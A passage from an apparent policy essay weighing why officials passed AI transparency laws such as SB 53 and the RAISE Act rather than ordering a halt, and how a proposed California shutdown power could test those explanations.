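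A third possibility is that officials are following public opinion fairly accurately. Most voters prefer standards to a halt, and officials have passed rules without ordering a halt. If so, the fifth premise is sound and the weak one is the second, that support for a slowdown extends to a halt. But voters in the June poll wanted companies to build safety measures into their models, and the laws officials signed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, fall short of that because they mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. Officials seem to have gone as far toward the public's position as the industry would tolerate, and blame avoidance or lobbying would explain the remaining gap better than public opinion does.

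California could soon help distinguish between these explanations. If the legislature creates the shutdown power and an AI system then causes serious harm, the next governor will have the authority to act and will face a visible danger. If the governor still refused to act, the reason would have to be conviction, industry pressure or fear of the losses from a shutdown.
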